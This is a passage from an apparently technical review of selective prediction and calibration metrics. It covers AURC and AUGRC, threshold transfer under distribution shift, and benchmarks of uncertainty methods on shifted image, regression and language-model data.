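At any single threshold, the generalized risk equals the selective risk times the acceptance rate. The choice between the two risks matters only when the tester averages over thresholds.

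### AURC, excess AURC and AUGRC

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all the steps, so lower is better. In the example, AURC is about 0.46 when the error comes first, from (1 + 0.50 + 0.33 + 0.25 + 0.20)/5, and 0.04 when the error comes last. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as the expected selective risk at a target acceptance rate chosen uniformly at random.

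AURC depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the order of its predictions. Excess AURC is meant to isolate the order by subtracting the AURC of an ideal order, which puts every error last. It is 0.42 for the first case in the example and 0 for the second. But the subtraction does not fully remove the effect of accuracy. In a large test set with error rate e, a random order has an AURC of e, and the ideal order has one of e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e). The excess AURC of a random order is therefore 0.18 for a model that is wrong 20% of the time and 0.05 for one that is wrong 5% of the time, although both orders are equally useless. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) divides the excess by its value for a random order. The resulting relative AURC is 0 for an ideal order and 1 for a random one at any error rate.

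The area under the generalized curve (AUGRC) is the average of the generalized risks, which is 0.20 with the error first and 0.04 with it last. For large test sets, Traub and colleagues derive the formula

AUGRC = (1 − A) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²,

where a is the accuracy and A is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The second term is the lowest value possible at that accuracy, and the first is the cost of a bad order. AUGRC is also half the probability that, of two predictions drawn at random, either both are wrong or only the more confident one is.

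### How much a confident error should count

Traub and colleagues argue that AURC gives far too much weight to confident errors. Moving the one error through all five positions shows what they mean.

| Position of the error | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most confident) | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 5 (least confident) | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Each place the error moves up the confidence ranking adds 0.04 to AUGRC. Moving it from fifth to fourth adds 0.05 to AURC, but moving it from second to first adds 0.20, because the selective risk is then 100% when the model accepts only one prediction.

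The difference grows with the size of the test set. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) rewrites AURC as a weighted average of the errors, where each error's weight depends only on its confidence rank. In a large sample, an error more confident than a share G of all predictions has a weight of −ln(1 − G) in AURC and G in AUGRC. Among 10,000 predictions, an error on the most confident one counts 14 times as much as an error on the middle-ranked one under AURC, and twice as much under AUGRC.

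As a result, AURC can improve when accuracy and ordering both get worse. Suppose models P and Q each answer 20 questions, ranked from most to least confident. P makes two errors, in first and last place, and Q makes three, in places 9, 10 and 11. P is more accurate, and it gives a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one in 50% of pairs, compared with 47% for Q. Yet P has the worse AURC, at 0.18 compared with 0.12 for Q. Its AUGRC is better, at 0.053 compared with 0.083, which is consistent with its higher accuracy and better ordering.

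Traub and colleagues found a real case of this kind on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One method was more accurate than another and ranked its predictions better by confidence, but had a worse AURC. The more accurate method made 446 errors, but four very confident ones produced the peaks in the first quarter of its curve. The photographs behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or mislabeled. In a benchmark of 13 confidence scores, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of six datasets.

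AURC's heavier weight on confident errors can be appropriate when a user will accept only the most confident 1% of answers, since errors among those answers matter far more than the order of the rest. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, train language models with a reward based on the AURC weights, and argue that the emphasis makes sense because a very confident answer stays accepted even at strict thresholds. A tester who knows roughly what acceptance rate the system will use can report the selective risk at that rate instead of choosing between AURC and AUGRC. If the rate is unknown, AUGRC is the better summary, especially if some labels may be wrong. If a tester does use AURC, checking the labels of the ten most confident errors by hand takes little time and may change the result.

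### What the order leaves out

All these measures use confidence only to rank the predictions, so any change that keeps the order, such as squaring every confidence, leaves the curve unchanged. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a study of when language models should abandon a line of reasoning, confirmed this by squaring its scores, taking their square roots and passing them through an S-shaped function. The selective accuracy curves overlapped exactly. Adding random noise, which changes the order, lowered them.

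The earlier model Z assigned a confidence of 0.8 to half its answers and 0.4 to the other half, and was right at those rates. If it assigned 0.99 and 0.98 instead, its risk-coverage curve would not change, but its calibration error would rise from 0 to 0.385. A good curve is therefore evidence that wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than right ones, but not that answers given a confidence of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. Good calibration doesn't guarantee a good curve either. Model X, which assigned 0.6 to every answer, is perfectly calibrated but has a flat curve.

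Calibration is still useful in selective prediction because it ties the confidence threshold to a level of risk. Luo and colleagues note that if a model is perfectly calibrated, accepting only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 keeps the selective risk below 0.2. Without calibration, the tester has to find the threshold from labelled data.

The two properties can move in opposite directions. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) compared a single network with the average of two networks on 917 images of cervical cells. Averaging halved the AURC, from 0.0045 to 0.0022, but raised ECE from 0.025 to 0.034. They attribute this to averaging pulling confidences towards the middle of the scale, which hurts calibration but also makes either network's confident mistakes less confident. With about 183 test images in each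 of five folds, the ECE difference could be partly noise, although it had the same sign in four folds. The averaged model made no errors on its most confident 72.8% of images, compared with 18.3% for the single network, but it missed more abnormal images overall (14, compared with 10). The curve counts missed abnormalities and false alarms equally, so a clinic would need to weight errors by how serious they are.

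With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence, although it is often described as preserving the order of predictions. It preserves the order of the classes for each input, but it preserves the order of inputs by confidence only when there are two classes. Suppose a model gives one image the probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The confidences become 0.51 and 0.63, so the second image moves ahead of the first. A tester should therefore draw the risk-coverage curve from the confidences the finished system will use.

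### Ties, end points and small samples

Two programs can compute different AURCs from the same predictions. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) describes faults in two earlier implementations. The first concerns ties. No threshold can separate predictions with equal confidence, but one program accepted them one at a time, in arbitrary order. If all five predictions in the example had a confidence of 1, that program could return an AURC anywhere from 0.04 to 0.46, depending on their order in the data file. The correct procedure is to accept all tied predictions in one step.

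The second fault is at the left-hand end of the curve. If 60% of a model's predictions have a confidence of exactly 1, no threshold gives an acceptance rate between 0 and 60%. Another program counted the risk in such a gap as zero, which gives better scores to models with many predictions tied at the highest confidence. The 2022 study instead fills the gap with the risk at the lowest nonzero acceptance rate available. If a model makes five predictions with equal confidence and one is wrong, its AURC is therefore 0.20.

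Ties are common because networks often produce confidences that round to 1, as every value above about 0.9998 does in 16-bit arithmetic. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) recommends using higher numerical precision or adding a little random noise to break ties. Noise gives a usable threshold, but it doesn't separate the correct tied answers from the wrong ones.

The method of integration also matters in small samples. Albzour and Lam join the points with straight lines, start at the first accepted prediction, and divide by the width of the coverage range. This gives the first case in the five-prediction example an AURC of 0.42 instead of 0.46. The large-sample formula for AUGRC gives 0.18 and 0.02 for the two cases, instead of the step-by-step averages of 0.20 and 0.04. The gap is the error rate divided by twice the number of predictions, so it becomes negligible in large test sets.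 For coding AUGRC from its weights, the appendix by Traub and colleagues gives the contribution of an error at rank t among N predictions as (N − t − 1)/N², but the sum it comes from gives (N − t + 1)/N².

With cross-validation, the tester trains a separate model for each fold and can either draw one curve per fold or pool all the predictions into a single curve. Pooling assumes that a confidence of 0.95 from one fold's model ranks correctly against 0.94 from another's. In the Pap smear study, the single network's AURC was 0.0045 averaged over folds but 0.0072 when pooled, partly because each fold had its own temperature. Albzour and Lam base their comparisons on the separate folds, as does *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026). Separate curves suit a comparison of training methods, but the pooled curve is closer to actual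 use if one threshold will apply to outputs from several models.

The AURC computed from a finite sample is also a biased estimate of the AURC with unlimited data. In the example with the error last, the AURC is 0.04, while an ideal ordering with the same 20% error rate has an AURC of 0.021 with unlimited data. Zhou and colleagues proved that the usual estimator converges to the correct value, and that its error shrinks slightly more slowly than the inverse square root of the number of labels.

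Random variation is the larger problem when labels are scarce. Suppose a model with 300 labelled predictions is wrong on 10% of them. An ideal order would have an AURC of about 0.005, but a single error in first place contributes 0.021 to AURC and only 0.003 to AUGRC. The left-hand end of the curve always depends on very few cases. At an acceptance rate of 5%, 300 labels leave 15 predictions, and one error changes the selective risk by almost 7 percentage points. For the same reason, a good AURC is weak evidence about the order among the few top-scored candidates that an optimizer would pick. Traub and colleagues used 500 bootstrap samples to check whether their rankings of methods were stable, and the same procedure gives an interval around a single curve.

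### Sorting familiar and unfamiliar inputs together

A change of inputs can worsen a model's ranking of its predictions by confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) measured the gap between each model's curve and the ideal one on increasingly distorted photographs, and on tissue images from a hospital that supplied no training data. The gap grew as the distortions became more severe. Temperature scaling improved ECE considerably but did not help close the gap, whereas ensembles improved the ranking.

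Ranking by confidence can also fail when familiar and unfamiliar inputs are mixed, even if it works well within each kind. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) gave an early demonstration in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained a model to find answers in passages from SQuAD, a collection based on Wikipedia, and tested it on equal numbers of questions from SQuAD and from one of five other collections. The model was right on 81% of SQuAD questions but on only 18% to 48% of the others. Its confidence was lower on the unfamiliar questions, but not by enough to match the drop in accuracy. Answers with a confidence of 0.6 were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time elsewhere, so sorting by confidence gave similar ranks to answers with very different chances of being right.

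Overconfidence does not affect the risk-coverage curve if it distorts every confidence in the same way, because the inputs stay in the same order. If it affects one group of inputs more than another, it moves that group's errors up the confidence ranking, which can change the curve. Kamath and colleagues found that a model's own confidence worked well for choosing which questions to answer when all the questions came from one source, but poorly when the sources were mixed.

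Their remedy was to train a second model to predict whether the first was right, based on the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the first model's five highest probabilities. They trained it on SQuAD and one unfamiliar collection, which was always different from the one used in the test.

| Confidence score | Questions answered at 80% accuracy | Questions answered at 90% accuracy |
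|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 48% | 21% |
| Second model, trained on SQuAD only | 54% | 27% |
| Second model, trained on SQuAD and another collection | 56% | 29% |
| Ideal order | 75% | 67% |

Exposure to one kind of unfamiliar question thus helped somewhat with another, though most of the gap to the ideal ranking remained. To get these figures, Kamath and colleagues used the test labels to find the acceptance rate at which accuracy was 80%, which a deployed system cannot do. The experiment therefore measures how well each score ranks the answers, but not whether a threshold chosen beforehand would have given 80% accuracy.

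Jürgens and colleagues compared uncertainty scores for a model that identifies molecules from their mass spectra, using test molecules chosen to differ in structure from all the training molecules. For the model's first choice of molecule, the relative AURC was 0.37 for ordinary confidence and 0.35 for the total uncertainty of an ensemble. The estimate of epistemic uncertainty alone did worse, at 0.44. Two measures of distance from the training data scored about 0.98, almost the same as a random order. This is probably because success depended on how many similar candidates competed with the right one, which has little to do with how unusual the spectrum is.

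### Carrying a threshold to new data

A model can exceed a target risk on new inputs even if it still ranks its answers well. Suppose that on familiar data, answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 are right 95% of the time and the rest 70% of the time. On new data, these figures fall to 80% and 40%. The more confident answers are still right more often, but a threshold of 0.9, chosen for a risk of 5%, now gives a risk of 20%.

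Statistical guarantees do not remove this problem. A common method counts the errors among the accepted answers in a labelled sample and computes an upper bound on the true error rate at, say, 95% confidence. It then picks the loosest threshold whose bound is below the target. For a target of 10%, this requires at least 29 accepted answers with no errors, or 100 with at most four. But the bound applies only if the new inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled sample.

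In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when that condition fails. They set thresholds for a target risk of 10% on multiple-choice science questions, then changed the wording of the prompt. The results for Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, were as follows.

| Prompt | Threshold | Selective risk | Acceptance rate |
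|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Set on this prompt | 7.3% | 87% |
| Formal wording | Carried over | 7.8% | 90% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Carried over | 20.3% | 67% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Set anew on this prompt | 6.7% | 36% |

Asking the model to reason step by step made it less confident, so it declined more questions, but the risk still rose to twice the target. This was higher than its 12.6% error rate when it answered every question under the original prompt. The last row shows that its confidence still separated good answers from bad ones. A stricter threshold met the target, but finding it required labelled answers to the new prompt.

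Salem and colleagues also kept the prompt fixed and changed the mix of questions. They set the threshold on equal shares of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a mix in which half were hard. The average risk was 9.9%, just within the 10% target, but the risk exceeded the target in 47% of 500 random splits of the data, compared with 11% when the mix stayed the same. Even 11% is above the nominal 5%, and Salem and colleagues attribute this excess to the small labelled sample. The method also tries 100 thresholds without correcting for the number of attempts.

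In that experiment, "hard" questions were those on which the model itself had low confidence, which could exaggerate the effect. When a different model's confidence defined difficulty, the risk exceeded the target in 31% of splits. Separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions reduced this to 2%, because each threshold has to meet the target within its own group, whatever the mix of questions. The same approach would protect the earlier two-region model from a growing share of inputs from region B, if the tester has labels from B and the system can recognize inputs from it. The approach doesn't help in a far region, where no labels exist.

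A transferred threshold can also be too strict. Salem and colleagues applied a threshold from MMLU-Pro, a harder set of questions with ten options each, to the science questions. With it, Llama-3.1-8B answered 29% of the science questions and the two other models answered none. Llama-3.1-8B answered 70% with a threshold set on 500 labelled science questions.

Thresholds do sometimes transfer. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds for long factual answers on one benchmark and applied them to another, where the risk stayed broadly in line with the targets. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) gave a model 6 frames of each video instead of 18. At the same threshold, the selective risk went from 17.9% to 18.2%, while the acceptance rate fell from 88% to 79%. With about 250 accepted answers in each condition, a change in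 risk of a few points could have gone undetected, but not one as large as Qwen's.

The acceptance rate can be measured without labels, but in these examples it was not a reliable warning of increased risk. It fell in both the video test and the reasoning test, while the risk held steady in one and nearly tripled in the other. A tester can keep the acceptance rate constant on new data by moving the threshold, but this does not keep the risk at its target.

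Checking a transferred threshold takes fewer labels than drawing a new curve, because only accepted answers count towards the selective risk. If 20 of 100 randomly chosen accepted answers from the new region are wrong, the 95% interval for the risk runs from about 13% to 29%, which rules out a target of 10%. The threshold must be fixed before anyone looks at these labels. The thyroid study, for example, chooses its thresholds on one part of the data and applies each once, unchanged, to another.

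## Testing on labelled shifted data

A tester who has labelled examples from new conditions can measure calibration there directly. How far the result extends to other conditions depends on how the tester built the test set.

### Ways to build a shifted test set

The easiest method is graded synthetic corruption, which damages the inputs of an ordinary test set in controlled steps, for example by blurring photographs. Each photograph keeps its original label, so nobody has to label it again. A blurred cat is harder for anyone to recognize, so a calibrated model has to become less confident as the blur increases, and the test shows whether its confidence falls enough. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* classifies such corruption as covariate shift and contrasts it with removing evidence, for example by showing a model fewer frames of a video,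 which leaves less information about the answer.

Other test sets use natural changes of place, device or population, such as X-rays from a different hospital. These are closer to the data a model will receive in deployment, but several things usually change together. If the scanner, the patients and the share of sick patients all differ, an evaluator can't tell which difference caused a bad result. Data can also shift naturally over time. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares language models on questions from 2023 and from the last five months of 2025, after the knowledge cutoff of every model it tests.

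If the model predicts a number, the tester can hold out a range of outcomes from training. A model that counts cells might train on images with 51 to 150 cells and then be tested on images with 1 to 200. The tester knows which images lie outside the training range and by how much. This test resembles using a model to look for a molecule that binds more strongly than any in its training data.

Finally, a tester can use inputs that belong to none of the model's classes. This can show whether confidence falls, but not whether it is calibrated.

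### Eighty distortions

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues ran a comparison that several later studies used as a template. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on copies of the test images distorted in 16 ways, each at five intensities. They compared an ordinary network with several methods for improving its uncertainty estimates. These included temperature scaling, ensembles of ten networks, and dropout, which averages many predictions made with random parts of the network switched off. They also included stochastic variational inference (SVI), which learns a distribution over the network's weights, and versions of dropout and SVI that need less computation because they affect only the last layer.

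The table gives the quartiles of ECE over the 80 distorted versions of each test set.

| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
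| Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling did better than the ensemble at the lower quartile but clearly worse at the upper one. A tester who had tried only mild distortions might have picked the wrong method. Size alone did not explain the ensemble's advantage, since networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated than the originals. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ones.

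Some of these differences do not show up in accuracy. When Ovadia and colleagues rotated handwritten digits or moved them sideways, accuracy fell by similar amounts for every method, but the Brier scores diverged. SVI had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary digits but by far the best Brier score on the strongly shifted ones. It did not do as well on larger problems. In a test on advertising clicks, SVI trained poorly and had an ECE of 0.254, compared with a median of 0.097 for the ordinary network.

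Ovadia and colleagues shifted the click data by replacing categories with random ones at increasing rates. Under this shift, temperature scaling gave worse calibration than no adjustment, with a median ECE of 0.113. Ensembles had the best Brier score at most levels of randomization, but dropout overtook them once more than 60% of the categories were random. The ensembles stayed fairly well calibrated but lost resolution faster than the other methods.

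Inputs from outside the known classes have no correct label, so Ovadia and colleagues could report only histograms of confidence and of entropy, which measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes. Most of the digit classifiers were very confident about images that were not digits. When the CIFAR-10 classifiers were given photographs of house numbers, temperature scaling produced the highest entropy, although ensembles were better calibrated on heavily distorted images. A method can therefore respond well to inputs from outside the known classes without being the best calibrated on difficult inputs from within them.

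Van der Lende, Ferrao and Müller-Hof (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes*, repeated the test with two kinds of layered Gaussian process, using protein measurements and recordings of brain activity. One was well calibrated on ordinary test data, but ensembles were more robust when the researchers altered the input features. In both studies, good calibration on familiar data did not reliably predict which method would stay calibrated after the shift.

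### Why one temperature cannot fit both kinds of input

Temperature scaling can succeed on familiar data and fail on shifted data. For example, suppose a network chooses between two classes. On familiar images, its raw scores for the two classes differ by 4, and it is right 90% of the time. On distorted images, the difference shrinks to 3, but accuracy falls to 65%. At temperature T, the network's confidence in the higher-scoring class is 1/(1 + e^(−difference/T)).

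| Temperature | Confidence, familiar | Confidence minus accuracy, familiar | Confidence, distorted | Confidence minus accuracy, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no scaling) | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| 1.82 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.79 | −0.11 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| 4.85 | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.65 | 0 |

A temperature of 1.82, fitted on familiar images, removes the calibration error on those images but only about a third of the error on distorted ones. No single temperature suits both sets of images. If a network is underconfident on familiar data, the fitted temperature is below 1, and scaling raises confidence everywhere, including on shifted inputs where it may already be too high. That would explain the result on advertising clicks. If the fitted temperature is close to 1, scaling changes almost nothing, which would be consistent with the ECE staying at 0.40 on the cloudy satellite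 images.

*Beyond Accuracy* tested two other remedies on those satellite images. Ensembles helped somewhat but left large errors. Replacing the last stage of the classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved its overconfidence under heavy cloud, at about the same accuracy. Unlike a fixed temperature, a Gaussian process can become less confident on inputs far from its training data, provided that the features it receives for those inputs are also far from the training features.

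### Prediction intervals on new ranges and in new places

*How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) tested ten methods of estimating uncertainty on models that predict a number from a small image. The benchmark has twelve datasets, including four extra versions of the two synthetic ones. Before each test, the researchers adjusted the prediction intervals to contain exactly 90% of the true values in a validation set that resembled the training data. Any shortfall from 90% on the test set, beyond sampling noise, therefore came from the change in the data.

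Five of the methods give an interval for every image. One of them, conformal prediction, adds and subtracts a fixed margin based on the errors on the validation set. It guarantees 90% coverage on average, but only if the new data are exchangeable with the validation data, as they are when both come from the same source. Another, a "Gaussian" network, predicts a mean and a variance. The table shows results for these two, for an ensemble of five Gaussian networks, and for a single Gaussian network that declines unfamiliar images.

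| Dataset and change in the test data | Conformal | Gaussian | Gaussian ensemble | Gaussian with abstention | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell counts, no change | 91% | 90% | 90% | 91% | 95% |
| Cell counts, beyond both ends of the range | 55% | 54% | 59% | 89% | 54% |
| Cell counts, gap in the middle | 64% | 66% | 71% | 89% | 49% |
| Chair angles, no change | 91% | 90% | 91% | 90% | 97% |
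| Chair angles, beyond both ends | 62% | 62% | 62% | 90% | 66% |
| Chair angles, gap in the middle | 66% | 69% | 73% | 91% | 65% |
| Wealth from satellite images, other African countries | 87% | 84% | 87% | 85% | 94% |
| Heart volume, relaxed instead of contracted | 60% | 73% | 80% | 75% | 71% |
| Brain tumour size, other scans from the same collection | 89% | 87% | 87% | 88% | 97% |
| Skin lesion size, Austria to Australia | 71% | 80% | 82% | 82% | 85% |
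| Cell nuclei in tissue, other hospitals | 84% | 59% | 55% | 60% | 91% |
| Building area, American cities to rural Austria | 64% | 70% | 81% | 77% | 65% |

Coverage was almost exactly right when the data did not change. On the six real datasets, none of the five methods that always answer reached 90% coverage. Repeating part of the evaluation with 80% and 95% intervals gave similar results.

The averages for the held-out ranges understate the failure, because about half of the cell test images and two thirds of the chair test images lie inside the training range. If coverage stayed at 90% for those images, the five methods covered only about 10% to 27% of the cell counts beyond the ends of the range, and four of the five covered 7% or less of the chair angles beyond the ends. Coverage inside the gaps was better, at roughly 40% to 50% for cells and 20% to 45% for chairs, perhaps because the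 models had seen examples on both sides of each gap.

The abstaining version declines an image if its internal features in the network fall in a region where training images were rare. The threshold is set to accept 95% of the validation images. This worked almost perfectly on the synthetic datasets but helped much less on the real ones. For heart volumes it declined 29% of the images, yet coverage rose only from 73% to 75%. A similar method based on the distance to the nearest training images declined 16% of the rural Austrian images, and coverage among the rest fell from 70% to 65%. Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain the difference between synthetic and real data, but they suggest that real images may need better models of which inputs are familiar.

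Rejecting images with high predicted variance did not reliably screen out bad predictions. In the test with a gap in the cell counts, this method accepted 97% of the images, and the prediction intervals contained the true count for 65% of those. The network's predicted variance was not noticeably higher for counts missing from its training data.

The strangest result came from the tissue images, where the Gaussian network's intervals were on average wider than the conformal ones on validation images but covered far fewer of the true values at the new hospitals. Gustafsson and colleagues found no explanation for this either. Results also varied between training runs. On the building images, the coverage of quantile regression, which predicts the ends of the interval directly, averaged 76% but varied by about 9 percentage points across five models, so testing only one trained model may give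 a misleading estimate of the method's coverage.

### Reporting results by distance from the training data

An average over a shifted test set depends on how far its inputs lie from the training data. Gustafsson and colleagues widened the range of cell counts in steps and found that coverage dropped at each step. Either gradual or sudden failure could produce this pattern. If coverage were 90% everywhere inside the training range and 20% everywhere outside it, the average over their five test sets would fall from 90% to about 76%, 66%, 60% and 55%, only because the share of images outside the range grows.

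The remedy is to report results separately at each distance:

1. Choose a measure of distance before looking at the outcomes. It could be the intensity of a distortion, the number of years since the training data ended, or the distance to the nearest training examples in some set of features.
2. Divide the test inputs into groups by distance, with enough labels in each. For 90% intervals, 100 labels give a standard error of 3 percentage points.
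3. In each group, report the number of labels, the accuracy or average error, the average confidence or interval width, and a calibration measure with the score a perfectly calibrated model would get.
4. Use equally large groups if the measure is ECE, because its bias depends on the number of labels.
5. State the largest distance tested.

The measure of distance is often the weak point of these tests. Gustafsson and colleagues replaced the rural Austrian test images with images from Vienna or from a county in Washington State, which they expected to be closer to the American cities in the training data, but found no clear trend in coverage. They had more success measuring distance by how much the model's average error rose from validation to test data. Coverage was generally worse where the error rose more, although the tissue images were again an exception. This measure requires labels,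 so it cannot be used to detect a new shift before someone has tested the model on it. A distance computed from the model's own features can miss a shift, because the model may give an unusual input ordinary features. Reporting two measures, at least one of them independent of the model, guards against this.

When outcomes are noisy, sorting test cases by their true outcome can make even ideal forecasts look miscalibrated, which is the forecaster's dilemma again. Suppose each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and independent noise, both with a standard normal distribution. Ideal 90% intervals then cover 90% of all outcomes but only 58% of those equal to 3, because many of those are so high partly due to large positive noise. The problem is small for cell counts, which the image almost completely determines, but a tester with noisy laboratory measurements should sort by the inputs or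 the predictions instead.

Separate reporting also matters when the conditions have no natural order. *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2026) keeps the model fixed, changes only the test condition, and finds patterns that the overall figures hide. For language models that work through a task in many steps, the number of steps taken can serve as the distance. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. Pooling all the steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the task. The models' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number.

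### Natural shifts and the cost of caution

For years, most research on calibration under dataset shift tested models on distorted photographs. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, used natural shifts in the data. Their eight tasks include mammograms from new scanners, tissue slides with different staining, wildlife photographs from new locations, and drawings of objects that appeared only in photographs during training. For each task, they trained six network designs from scratch and adapted four or five pretrained networks, each with five training losses, for a total of 420 models. They then applied ten ways of adjusting the probabilities after training.

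The most effective adjustments for single models were fitted partly on images unrelated to the task. Roschewitz and colleagues took photographs of textures, such as fabric or stone, and labelled each one as equally likely to belong to every class. They added about one texture for every ten familiar images used to fit the temperature. Calibration on shifted data improved across all eight datasets, which included mammograms and wildlife images.

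On five of the eight tasks, better calibration on shifted data came with worse calibration on familiar data. The temperature example suggests why. Fitting to images that warrant no confidence raises the temperature, which moves the model down the table. This reduces overconfidence on distorted inputs but increases underconfidence on familiar ones. A hospital that expects most of its scans to resemble the training data might reasonably reject that trade-off. To decide, it needs to know the model's calibration on both kinds of scan and estimate how often each will arrive.

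Pretraining helped more clearly. Networks pretrained on large general image collections were better calibrated on both familiar and shifted data than networks trained from scratch, whatever the adjustment. Among networks trained from scratch, calibration tended to get worse with size. A tester should still check whether the pretraining images included some from the "new" conditions, because the test inputs would then be closer to the training data than they seemed.

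Ensembles of three models were also better calibrated under shift than their members. Scaling each member's temperature before averaging gave better results on shifted data, while scaling the average afterwards gave better results on familiar data in most tasks. A likely reason is that averaging lowers confidence whenever the members disagree. If the members are already calibrated, their average tends to be underconfident on familiar data, but the lower confidence offsets some of the overconfidence on shifted data. Adding texture images often made the ensembles worse even on shifted data, possibly because the two steps together lowered confidence too far.

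### Language models on unfamiliar questions

Most recent studies of language models train or adjust a measure of confidence on one set of questions and test it on another. The test questions are shifted relative to the first set, but the language model's training data may have included similar material, and outsiders can rarely check whether it did.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) has a design similar to that of the image studies. It fits several adjustments on mathematics questions in one group of languages and tests them on another group, then does the same across mathematics datasets and across general question sets. Across languages, its best method had an ECE of 0.08 and a Brier score of 0.14, compared with 0.14 and 0.17 for the model's raw probabilities. A closely related method had a good ECE on familiar questions but did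 worse than the raw probabilities when fitted on one mathematics dataset and tested on another.

The size of the change matters here too. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a small predictor to estimate whether the model will answer correctly. The predictor worked on new datasets within the same subject but performed substantially worse when moved from factual questions to mathematics. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) suggests that such predictors learn which kinds of question are easy, and that this knowledge does not transfer. The average log-probability of the words in the answer needs no training and held up much better when the questions changed.

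A change of subject can also stop confidence scores from ranking right answers above wrong ones, which recalibration cannot fix. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, a November 2026 study of difficult biomedical questions, found that the probability of a right answer receiving higher confidence than a wrong one was close to 0.5, about chance level.

The result can also depend on which questions the predictor learned from. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) tests predictors that use a language model's internal activity. Predictors trained on different sources sometimes produced nearly reversed rankings on the same target questions. A study with only one training source could therefore misrepresent how well such predictors transfer.

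### What a pass or a failure supports

A single failure is enough to refute a general claim. The Gaussian network's 90% intervals covered 73% of the volumes in 1,276 heart images, with a sampling standard error of about 1 percentage point. This result refutes the claim that the intervals reach 90% coverage on heart images in general, even if they reach it on another dataset.

A pass supports much less, because the relevant sample size is the number of different shifts, not the number of images. Suppose a method passed tests on six shifts drawn at random from all those it will be applied to. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate for further shifts would still be 39%. With 16 shifts, the number of distortion types used by Ovadia and colleagues, it would be 17%. Both bounds are too optimistic, because researchers choose shifts for which labelled data exist, and an optimizer searching for high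 scores does not draw its inputs at random.

Success on one family of shifts has often not extended to another. Abstention based on internal features looked nearly solved on the synthetic datasets of Gustafsson and colleagues but failed on several of their real ones. Roschewitz and colleagues found that an adjustment that had achieved the best results on distorted photographs was no better than plain temperature scaling on natural shifts when both used the same texture images. They also found that label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly less than full certainty, gave the best raw probabilities under shift when combined with a second penalty on confident predictions. But when *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) applied label smoothing alone to language models and moved them from one set of factual questions to another, a version of ECE for free-form answers rose as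 high as 1.0, the worst possible value.

Nearly all the shifts in these benchmarks also make the task harder, so a method that merely lowers every confidence will look robust on them. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that language models were overconfident on hard tasks but underconfident on the easiest ones, so lowering every confidence would have made their calibration worse on the easiest tasks. Including at least one shift towards easier inputs exposes such a method. So does comparing it with a baseline that subtracts a constant, chosen on a different shift, from the original model's confidence.

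Developers who tune a method on a benchmark's shifts weaken the evidence further. Roschewitz and colleagues kept the strength of their training penalties fixed across all tasks, because a developer cannot tune that strength on conditions that have not yet occurred. Testers can apply the same principle by setting aside whole types of shift. If a developer chose a method using blur and noise, new photographs with other levels of blur are a weak test. Photographs from a different camera are a stronger one, provided nobody looks at their labels until the method is final.

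## Estimating calibration without labels from the new region

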